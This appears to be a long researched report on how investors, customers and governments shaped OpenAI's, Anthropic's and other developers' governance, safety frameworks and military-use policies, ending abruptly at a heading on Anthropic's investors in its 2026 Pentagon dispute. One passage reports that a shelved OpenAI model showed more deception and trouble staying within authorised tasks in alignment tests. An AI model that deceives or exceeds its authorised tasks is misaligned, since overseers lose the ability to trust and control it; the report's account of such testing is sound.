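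Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. But he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). He also acknowledged messages vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Three of the four directors who had approved Altman's dismissal resigned, according to Courthouse News.

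This is influence in the strict sense, since a director who took part has testified that an investor's action changed the board's decision. But it is much better evidence about Microsoft than about the venture funds. Few funds could credibly offer jobs to a startup's whole staff, and Microsoft, a strategic investor, had already put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The dispute was also about who should run OpenAI, and the company's use policy played no known part in it.

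### OpenAI's restructuring

Two years later investors got a change in OpenAI's legal structure, this time after putting the demand in writing. The old structure capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit in charge. When investors put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, the terms reportedly let them ask for the money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. It disclosed that its investment could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

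OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, meeting the deadline. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary equity. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

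OpenAI probably had its own reasons to restructure, since ordinary shares make it easier to raise money and go public. But the funding conditions also set a deadline for restructuring and a large penalty for missing it. No public evidence shows investors putting that much pressure on a company over a use policy.

Investors did not have the only say. OpenAI had first proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. The two officials let the final version go ahead on several conditions:

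- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
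- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. But it governs OpenAI's own conduct, and none of the five conditions specifies what customers may do. A director could follow all five and still vote to loosen the use policy for commercial reasons, unless the change raised a safety or security question.

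The two boards are also barely separate, because most of the same people sit on both. The terms may not last, either. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the structure who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price. In that case, prospective shareholders would have influenced OpenAI's safety terms before they invested.

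### Anthropic's share classes and its trust

Anthropic tried to settle who would control it before going public. It is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does not require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, so a member of the public harmed by misuse of Claude could not rely on it.

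The share classes do more to limit investors. Anthropic set them out in the registration statement that it filed in October 2026.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buyers in the listing, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
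| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders could still outvote someone who bought every Class A share in any general vote. That buyer could not choose any directors either, because the trust elects the majority and the founders elect the rest with their 50.1%. Strategic partners' shares usually convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer.

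*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, traces the trust to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people whose power to choose directors would grow in steps until they could choose most of the board.

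Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could defy the company's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026 Fortune described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination.

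Since the public filing, the argument has been about insiders' power more than investors'. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over. Even then, Mowshowitz expects it to focus on good corporate governance and doubts that it will act as a check on dangerous AI. One of its recent appointees is Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair.

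If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a weak guarantee of safety, but outside investors would still need the founders' support to win a general vote. The more realistic worry is that founders and employees want some of the same things as investors. Class E and Class F shares carry no financial rights, but their holders can own other shares that do. An employee with most of their savings in Anthropic stock may dislike an expensive restriction as much as any outside investor does.

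Strategic partners also keep their commercial power, so a supplier of computing power could cause Anthropic serious trouble even without voting rights. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held when it filed. It will have to get the rest from revenue, lenders or new shareholders.

### Gulf money

The need for capital led Anthropic to change one of the limits it had set for itself. It had been wary of money from Gulf governments, and in 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

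Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and was not happy about it. But Amodei estimated in the memo that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without that money. Amodei also wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's next large funding round that September.

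The memo is unusually good evidence of motive because it is an internal document in which the decision-maker gives the reason. Amodei expected to need the money and changed the rule before the deal. The memo does not show that an investor asked for anything.

The rule also concerned whose money Anthropic would take and did not change what customers could do with Claude. Amodei wanted purely financial investments that would give the Gulf states no leverage over the company. The standard NVCA agreement has optional clauses for this purpose, which deny foreign investors access to sensitive technical information and keep their voting stakes at or below 10%. These clauses limit what an investor can demand now, but they do less to stop the hope of further investment from influencing a company, a risk Amodei also acknowledged in his memo.

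### Revisions of the safety frameworks

Anthropic sets out its main safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI does so in its Preparedness Framework. Both documents describe dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them. Both companies revised their documents while raising very large sums.

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank round. The company stopped tracking mass persuasion as a risk under the framework and planned to handle it through its use policy and other rules. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that it would not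 meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter security standard. The company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process a model's weights. The change was closer in time to the product launch than to Anthropic's funding rounds that year, which came in March and September.

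The largest revision came in February 2026. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version no longer promised to do this regardless of what others did. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

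Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. Its dispute with the Pentagon was also approaching a crisis, so the dates alone fit pressure from investors and pressure from the government equally well. The timing of OpenAI's revision is no more informative, because both companies now raise money so often.

Both companies cited competitors when they explained why they had weakened their commitments, and neither mentioned its investors. A company would be unlikely to admit to investor pressure in public, so their silence is only weak evidence that there was none. Competitive and investor pressure also overlap. A developer that falls behind its rivals will find it harder to raise money, and Amodei argued in his Gulf memo that a developer without enough money will fall behind.

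Anthropic has since made a version of this argument to prospective shareholders. As Mowshowitz reads the registration statement, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Shareholders who buy on that basis would have reason to object to any commitment that held the research back. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

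### Two delays in 2026

Investors do not always get speed, as both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed a model in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

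While Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, it delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

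This was more than the registration statement had led investors to expect. Five weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had understood the statement to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The delay cost little by the measure used earlier for a venture fund. At a required return of 12% a year, receiving the same money six weeks later reduces its present value by about 1.3%. The cost could be higher if a rival took customers in that time, or lower because Anthropic kept selling its existing models. The safety benefit may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

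Neither company's stated reasons for its delay involved investors. The delays count against the strongest version of the weakening argument, in which the need for capital always overrides a safety commitment, but they are poor evidence that investors support such commitments. A company about to sell shares to the public has its own reasons to avoid a scandal, and Anthropic's outside shareholders could not have voted down the delay.

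## Defence funding and the rules on military use

A ban on military customers is one of the more expensive restrictions an AI company can adopt, because armed forces have large budgets and tend to keep the suppliers they choose. Since January 2024, several developers have dropped or relaxed such bans, while investors have put record sums into companies that sell to armed forces. But the first developers to change their rules did so before investment surged, and Google and Meta, which do not depend on venture capital, made similar changes.

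### How much investors have put into defence

PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investments, has published yearly totals going back to 2019.

| Period | Venture investment in defence technology ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.9 |
| 2020 | 20.7 |
| 2021 | 50.9 |
| 2022 | 34.1 |
| 2023 | 28.1 |
| 2024 | 27.3 |
| 2025 | 49.9 |
| 2026, first quarter | 19.8 |
| 2026, second quarter | about 17.4 |
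| 2026, third quarter | 37.9 |

The totals for 2019 to 2023 come from Javaheri's *2025 Vertical Snapshot* (2025) and those for 2024 and 2025 from Javaheri's *Defense Tech VC Trends* (2026), both PitchBook reports. The total for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Garfinkle's *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (2026). The third-quarter total comes from Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter total is implied by the growth rate reported there.

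PitchBook revises its figures heavily, so these numbers are not a reliable basis for concluding that investors put more into defence startups in one quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. In August 2025 PitchBook put the 2024 total at $37.9 billion, and six months later at $27.3 billion. It first put the opening quarter of 2025 at $9.3 billion, but Garfinkle's July 2026 article gives about $17 billion for the same quarter. Investment in the year to the first quarter of 2026 therefore grew by about 16% if the newer figure is used, or more than doubled if the older one is.

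The category is also broad. PitchBook includes dual-use companies, whose products have both civilian and military uses, even if their main market is civilian, so batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing appear alongside drones and missiles. Drones and other autonomous systems received $10.5 billion of the $54.8 billion of investment PitchBook counted in the year to June 2025. Only $564 million, about 1% of the total, went to the segment that covers missiles, hypersonic vehicles and directed-energy weapons. One of the largest "defence" rounds at the end of 2025 was $1.5 billion for Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI.

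Other counts for 2025 are much lower:

- S&P Global has $29 billion, nearly three times its 2020 figure.
- CB Insights, another data company, has $17.9 billion, up from $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*.
- Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) has $9.6 billion, followed by $14.6 billion in just the first five months of 2026.

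The highest estimate for 2025 is therefore about five times the lowest. All the estimates show strong growth, but they differ mostly because some include more civilian companies than others.

Much of the money goes to a few companies. Late-stage and growth rounds made up about 87% of PitchBook's 2025 total. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons and battlefield software, raised $2.5 billion in one round in June 2025, equal to 5% of PitchBook's total for the year and 14% of CB Insights'. Its valuation doubled to $61 billion over about the next year.

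Europe started from a lower base. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) reported that defence took 11.1% of European venture investment, up from 4% a year earlier according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026). Nexithon also reported that seven very large rounds accounted for over 85% of the $7.4 billion invested. The totals also depend on how the sector is defined. European startups in the narrower defence category raised $2.6 billion in 2025, but NATO Innovation Fund's *European Defence, Security & Resilience Startups Smash Record* (2026) reported $8.7 billion for that year because it included security and resilience.

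Most of these companies have no ban on military use to drop. Anduril, for example, has sold to armed forces from the start. If defence money has loosened the rules of general AI developers, it has done so indirectly.

### How the money could reach a use policy

Some venture funds have a defence thesis, meaning they tell their limited partners that they will invest in military or dual-use technology. *Who's Funding Defense Tech?* (Javaheri and Waldock, 2026) identified 140 such funds, which raised about $25.8 billion between 2019 and 2025. A fund like this would have reason to object if an AI company it had invested in refused military customers.

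A defence fund is unlikely to own much of a leading AI company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. All 140 funds together raised about a fifth of that in seven years. The funds are also more likely to pick companies that already want military work, so those companies' rules on military use may not result from the funding.

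Large general firms are better placed to influence AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and Mistral, and also in Anduril. Such a firm can gain from both kinds of investment when an AI developer lifts a military ban, because the developer gets a new customer and the defence company gets a better model. Javaheri and Waldock put Andreessen Horowitz in a cluster of just 11 investor groups that probably supplies more money to defence startups than any other cluster. OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on defending against drones in December 2024, eleven months after OpenAI dropped its military ban. There is no public evidence that a shared investor asked for the partnership or the policy change.

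Government contracts could influence a startup's use policy even if it has no defence investors. Garfinkle reports that young defence startups have sold shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their yearly revenue. If an AI startup could earn $5 million a year from an army, and investors valued that revenue at the same multiples, the contract would add $85 million to $250 million to the company's valuation in its next round. A founder who kept a ban on military use would forgo that increase as well as the revenue.

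But investors may be wrong about those prices. The American military can take years to move from a successful trial to a large order. Shield AI, a drone maker valued at $12.7 billion, still lacks a program of record, the dedicated line in the Pentagon's budget that makes a supplier's income secure. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, told Garfinkle that a startup could spend millions of dollars a month without any production contracts. The wait is less of a risk for a general-purpose AI company, which can sell a defence ministry roughly the same product it already sells to banks.

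The US government also supplies capital. In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation set up to serve American intelligence agencies, has backed nearly 480 companies. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has a programme that helps private funds borrow money if they invest in certain technologies. Javaheri and Waldock expect funds in the programme to invest more than $4 billion. Javaheri's *2024 Vertical Snapshot* (2024) lists the programme's first priorities, which included microelectronics, batteries and advanced materials but not general-purpose AI models.

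### Limited partners and weapons exclusions

Many pension funds, endowments and public banks have rules against investing in weapons. When one of them joins a venture fund as a limited partner, it can have its rule written into the fund's contract. The fund then cannot buy shares in an arms maker, so a startup that hopes for the fund's money has a reason to avoid weapons work. If the limited partner drops its rule, the startup loses that reason, though it can keep its ban on weapons work and nobody has asked it to do otherwise.

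The most important changes in Europe came from public institutions. The European Investment Bank, owned by the EU's member states, used to finance dual-use projects only if they expected more than half their revenue from civilian customers. It dropped that test in May 2024. In March 2025 it also made purely military projects eligible for loans, but it still excluded weapons and ammunition. Its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund, is one of the largest limited partners in European venture capital, and in January 2024 it launched a €175 million facility for funds that back defence technology. The NATO Innovation Fund, which had raised about $1 billion from allied governments by August 2023, invests in both startups and other venture funds.

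In 2025 two private institutions, UBS Asset Management and Allianz Global Investors, also relaxed weapons exclusions in some of their sustainable funds. Those funds mostly buy listed shares and bonds, so the changes affect startups only indirectly, but they made it easier for other institutions to do the same.

These changes probably mattered a great deal to European drone makers and very little to general AI developers. A company that earned 5% of its revenue from military customers and the rest from civilian ones would have easily passed the European Investment Bank's old test. European exclusions also never cut off funding, because Americans were willing to invest. Nexithon Technologies puts the American share of Europe's defence funding at 47%. PitchBook's *Defense Tech* page reports that deals with at least one foreign investor made up 98% of the value of European defence deals in the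 first part of 2026.

The dates do not help the argument either. OpenAI dropped its military ban four months before the European Investment Bank changed its revenue test.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Most developers never had a detailed military rule, and few of the policies in Klyman's comparison mentioned weapons. OpenAI was an exception. Until 10 January 2024, its policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples.

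The new version told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the words "military and warfare" had been removed. The rule on weapons became slightly wider, since it now named their use as well as their development. But the policy no longer banned military customers as a group, so an army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork, computer security or planning, as long as it did not use it to make or fire weapons.

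Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that this line was hard to defend, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought OpenAI had moved from a standard based on safety towards one based on law.

OpenAI first said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer. A spokesperson then told Army Technology, a trade publication, that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed projects such as the cybersecurity tools OpenAI was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI had begun that work before it changed the policy. The year before the change, it had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

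OpenAI has since added conditions. By November 2025, its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) added the company's existing national security principles to the policy and required its approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Less than three years earlier, the company had still banned military customers.

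Anthropic instead kept its general ban in place. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions that allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and the design or use of weapons still applied to those agencies. Anthropic said the exceptions were meant to enable beneficial uses, and at first limited them to models below a certain level of danger.

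Anthropic's current public policy remains strict. It bans software for targeting and fire control, fitting weapons to drones, and "battlefield management". Both OpenAI and Anthropic had made government work possible, but someone comparing only their public policies would conclude that OpenAI had loosened its rules in 2024 and Anthropic had not. Anthropic kept more of its restrictions, and its refusal to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

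### Meta and Google

Meta also used exceptions. The licence for its Llama models, which anyone can download, prohibited uses in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta announced that it would allow American defence and security agencies to use Llama, along with contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended the permission to allied governments, but the ban still applied to everyone else.

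Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta had no practical way to enforce its ban on military use against them, so the ban mainly excluded customers who complied with it, such as the US government.

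Google made the biggest change. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the whole list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition.

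Google's list was closer to a safety commitment than to a use policy. Google sets the rules for customers of its AI products in a separate document, which still prohibits dangerous and illegal activities.

### Smaller developers

The French developer Mistral had few restrictions on military use to remove. It released its best-known early models under a standard open-source licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to build AI systems for the battlefield, and presented the work as a contribution to Europe's independence. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models.

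The American venture firm General Catalyst is the best example of an investor with an interest in both an AI company and a defence company. It led Mistral's €600 million round in June 2024 and Helsing's €450 million round the following month. Mistral and Helsing announced a partnership about seven months later. General Catalyst may have introduced them, but they were the most prominent AI company and the most prominent defence startup in Europe, and would hardly have needed an introduction. The link between the shared investor and the partnership is only a correlation, and the example concerns a partnership rather than a rule for customers. Mistral has since had other sources of money, raising about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

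Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mostly to businesses, had one of the longer lists of prohibited uses in Klyman's comparison. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Palantir, a large supplier of software to armies and intelligence agencies, was already offering Cohere's models to its customers. Palantir has many civilian customers, so this does not prove that Cohere's models had reached a military customer. Cohere announced no change to its military rules at the time. Any allowances for Palantir's customers would be in a private contract. Cohere's nearest funding round in time was in July 2024, when a Canadian public pension manager led a $500 million investment.

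A Chinese hedge fund, rather than venture investors, funds DeepSeek. The licence for several of its earlier models prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. DeepSeek probably saw a familiar licence as the easiest way to get developers to adopt the model quickly. A company can evidently drop a military ban even when it has no venture investors and no obvious military customer.

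### Funding rounds and military customers

| Developer and change | Nearest funding | Nearest military contract or partnership |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | Purchase of employees' shares led by Thrive, still in progress | DARPA project, already under way |
| Anthropic announces exceptions, June 2024 | $2.75 billion from Amazon, three months earlier | Sales to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud, announced at the same time |
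| Meta announces exceptions, November 2024 | None needed | Work with defence contractors, announced at the same time |
| Google removes its list, February 2025 | None needed | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, five months later |

The evidence points to customers more than investors as the reason for these changes. OpenAI named a project that its old wording might have blocked. Anthropic announced its exceptions together with the product that needed them, and Meta named the contractors that would benefit. No comparable document links any of the changes to an investor's request.

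The boom in defence investment also came too late to explain the first two rule changes, which OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024. By PitchBook's count, investment fell by almost half between 2021 and 2023, stayed low in 2024 and rose sharply only in 2025. Investors might still have expected the boom, since funds with a defence thesis raised a record $7.1 billion in 2023. But those funds raised only $1.5 billion in 2024.

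Strategic investors are a more plausible source of influence. Two experts interviewed by The Intercept pointed out that Microsoft resold OpenAI's software and was a major defence contractor. Amazon ran the cloud service through which intelligence agencies would buy Claude. Both companies stood to earn money directly from military customers, so they had a stronger motive than an ordinary venture fund to influence the rules on military use. The public evidence does not establish that either did so.

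OpenAI would also have had its own motive. Shortly after the change, Palazzolo observed in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up the lucrative defence market, an opportunity that a company without outside investors could also have seen.

### What Google and Meta add

Google and Meta fund their AI research largely from advertising profits, so venture funds could not pressure them by threatening to withhold their next round. If venture capital were the main reason for looser military rules, these two companies should have kept theirs longer or changed them less. Instead, Meta made an exception similar to Anthropic's but broader, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons entirely, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their bans on weapons development.

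This points to causes that all four companies shared. The war in Ukraine had shown how useful drones and AI could be in combat, and the American government wanted to buy them. Staff opposition, which had pushed Google out of Project Maven in 2018, was no longer enough to stop military work. The companies also worried about falling behind one another, and about China.

Defenders of the weakening argument can reasonably reply that venture capital may have pushed Google and Meta indirectly. A technology's only supplier may be able to keep an army from using it by refusing to sell, but when there are several suppliers, a refusal mostly hands the sale to a competitor. A ban then achieves less for the same lost revenue. Venture investors helped create these competitors by funding much of the early growth of OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Anduril. The timing fits this account, since OpenAI and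 Anthropic changed their rules in the first half of 2024, before Meta and Google did.

This seems to be only part of the explanation. Google joined a large Pentagon cloud computing contract in December 2022, more than a year before OpenAI changed its policy. Microsoft and Amazon were selling to the American military long before that, so Google would have faced pressure to return to defence work even if there had been no startups. Google and Meta also gave competition between countries as their reason and did not mention startups, although companies do not always disclose their commercial motives.

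If the reply is even partly right, competition has spread the influence of venture capital to companies that never raised any, so comparing them with venture-backed companies would understate that influence.

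## Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Reporters spoke to Anthropic's investors while the outcome was uncertain, which makes this the best-documented case of investors reacting to a use policy that could cost them a lot of money. Several pressed the company to settle, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked it to drop the restrictions.

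### The demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude under a looser use policy than the public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

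Both bans existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an all-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for any legal purpose regardless of the supplier's use policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. The court record shows that a customer asked for this large loosening, and it contains no sign that investors were involved.

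Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law dated from before AI could piece together scattered data about millions of people. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, defence officials replied that the bans were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. The two sides disagreed over uses that might be legal but that Anthropic still objected to, and over who would decide. If the law had already forbidden everything Anthropic wanted to ban, the two versions of the contract would have forbidden the same things, leaving little to dispute.

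Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

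Amodei turned the demand down on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to it.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the American military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

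Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns about foreign attacks on military computer systems, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a product. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and because of this difference, courts later reached opposite results in two lawsuits.

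Talks continued anyway. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, wrote the memo that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

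OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the designation. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next week, Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, told a conference that the company's red lines "were the same as Anthropic's".

The contract extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit depends largely on rules the government writes. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at signing, which would protect the limit from later changes. The original wording on surveillance also relied on existing law, but after public criticism OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional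 domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's bans were stricter on paper than OpenAI's rules because they would have applied even to plainly legal uses. But OpenAI kept some technical control, since it would run its models only in the cloud with its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances, while Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A weaker rule that the supplier can monitor may prevent more misuse than a stronger one it cannot. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, disagreed and dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

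xAI, which had recently become part of the military contractor SpaceX, had accepted an all-lawful-use clause for classified systems a few days before the deadline, according to press reports. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April allowing any lawful government purpose. It stated that Google's models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful military decisions. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

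The four companies' investors overlap. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all committed money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave opposite answers to the same demand within two days. If shared investors had been setting the terms, the two companies' answers should have been more alike.

### Why the designation frightened investors

The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cited an estimate that $200 million was about 1% of the company's annual revenue. This overstates the loss because the agreement ran for two years. At $100 million a year, the contract was worth about half of 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, then $19 billion. Amodei had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

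Business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. At the March rate, that was roughly $15.2 billion a year. If the designation drove away about 0.7% of that business, it would cost Anthropic as much as losing the Pentagon contract. Losing a tenth would cost about $1.5 billion a year, fifteen times the value of the contract.

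Investors had just bought shares at a valuation of $380 billion, or 20 times the March revenue rate. At that multiple, losing the contract would reduce the company's value by about $2 billion, and losing a tenth of its business revenue would reduce it by about $30 billion.

How many customers would leave depended on how broadly the designation applied. Hegseth interpreted it to mean that a bank or carmaker with any military contract would have to stop using Claude altogether. Read literally, the order would also have stopped Amazon and Google from supplying Anthropic with computing power, since both sell to the armed forces. But in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

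Some investors feared that customers would leave Anthropic regardless of what the law said. A company that doesn't want the administration's attention may avoid a supplier the president has attacked, even if its lawyers think using that supplier is safe. Anthropic was also expected to list its shares soon, and their price would depend on continued growth in sales to businesses.

Dropping the bans would also have cost Anthropic revenue. If it had lost 40% of its non-business revenue, the loss would have been about $1.5 billion a year, the same as losing a tenth of its business revenue. Nobody knows how many customers would have left in either case, but the comparison explains why an investor interested only in money could have been unsure what Anthropic should do.

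### What investors did

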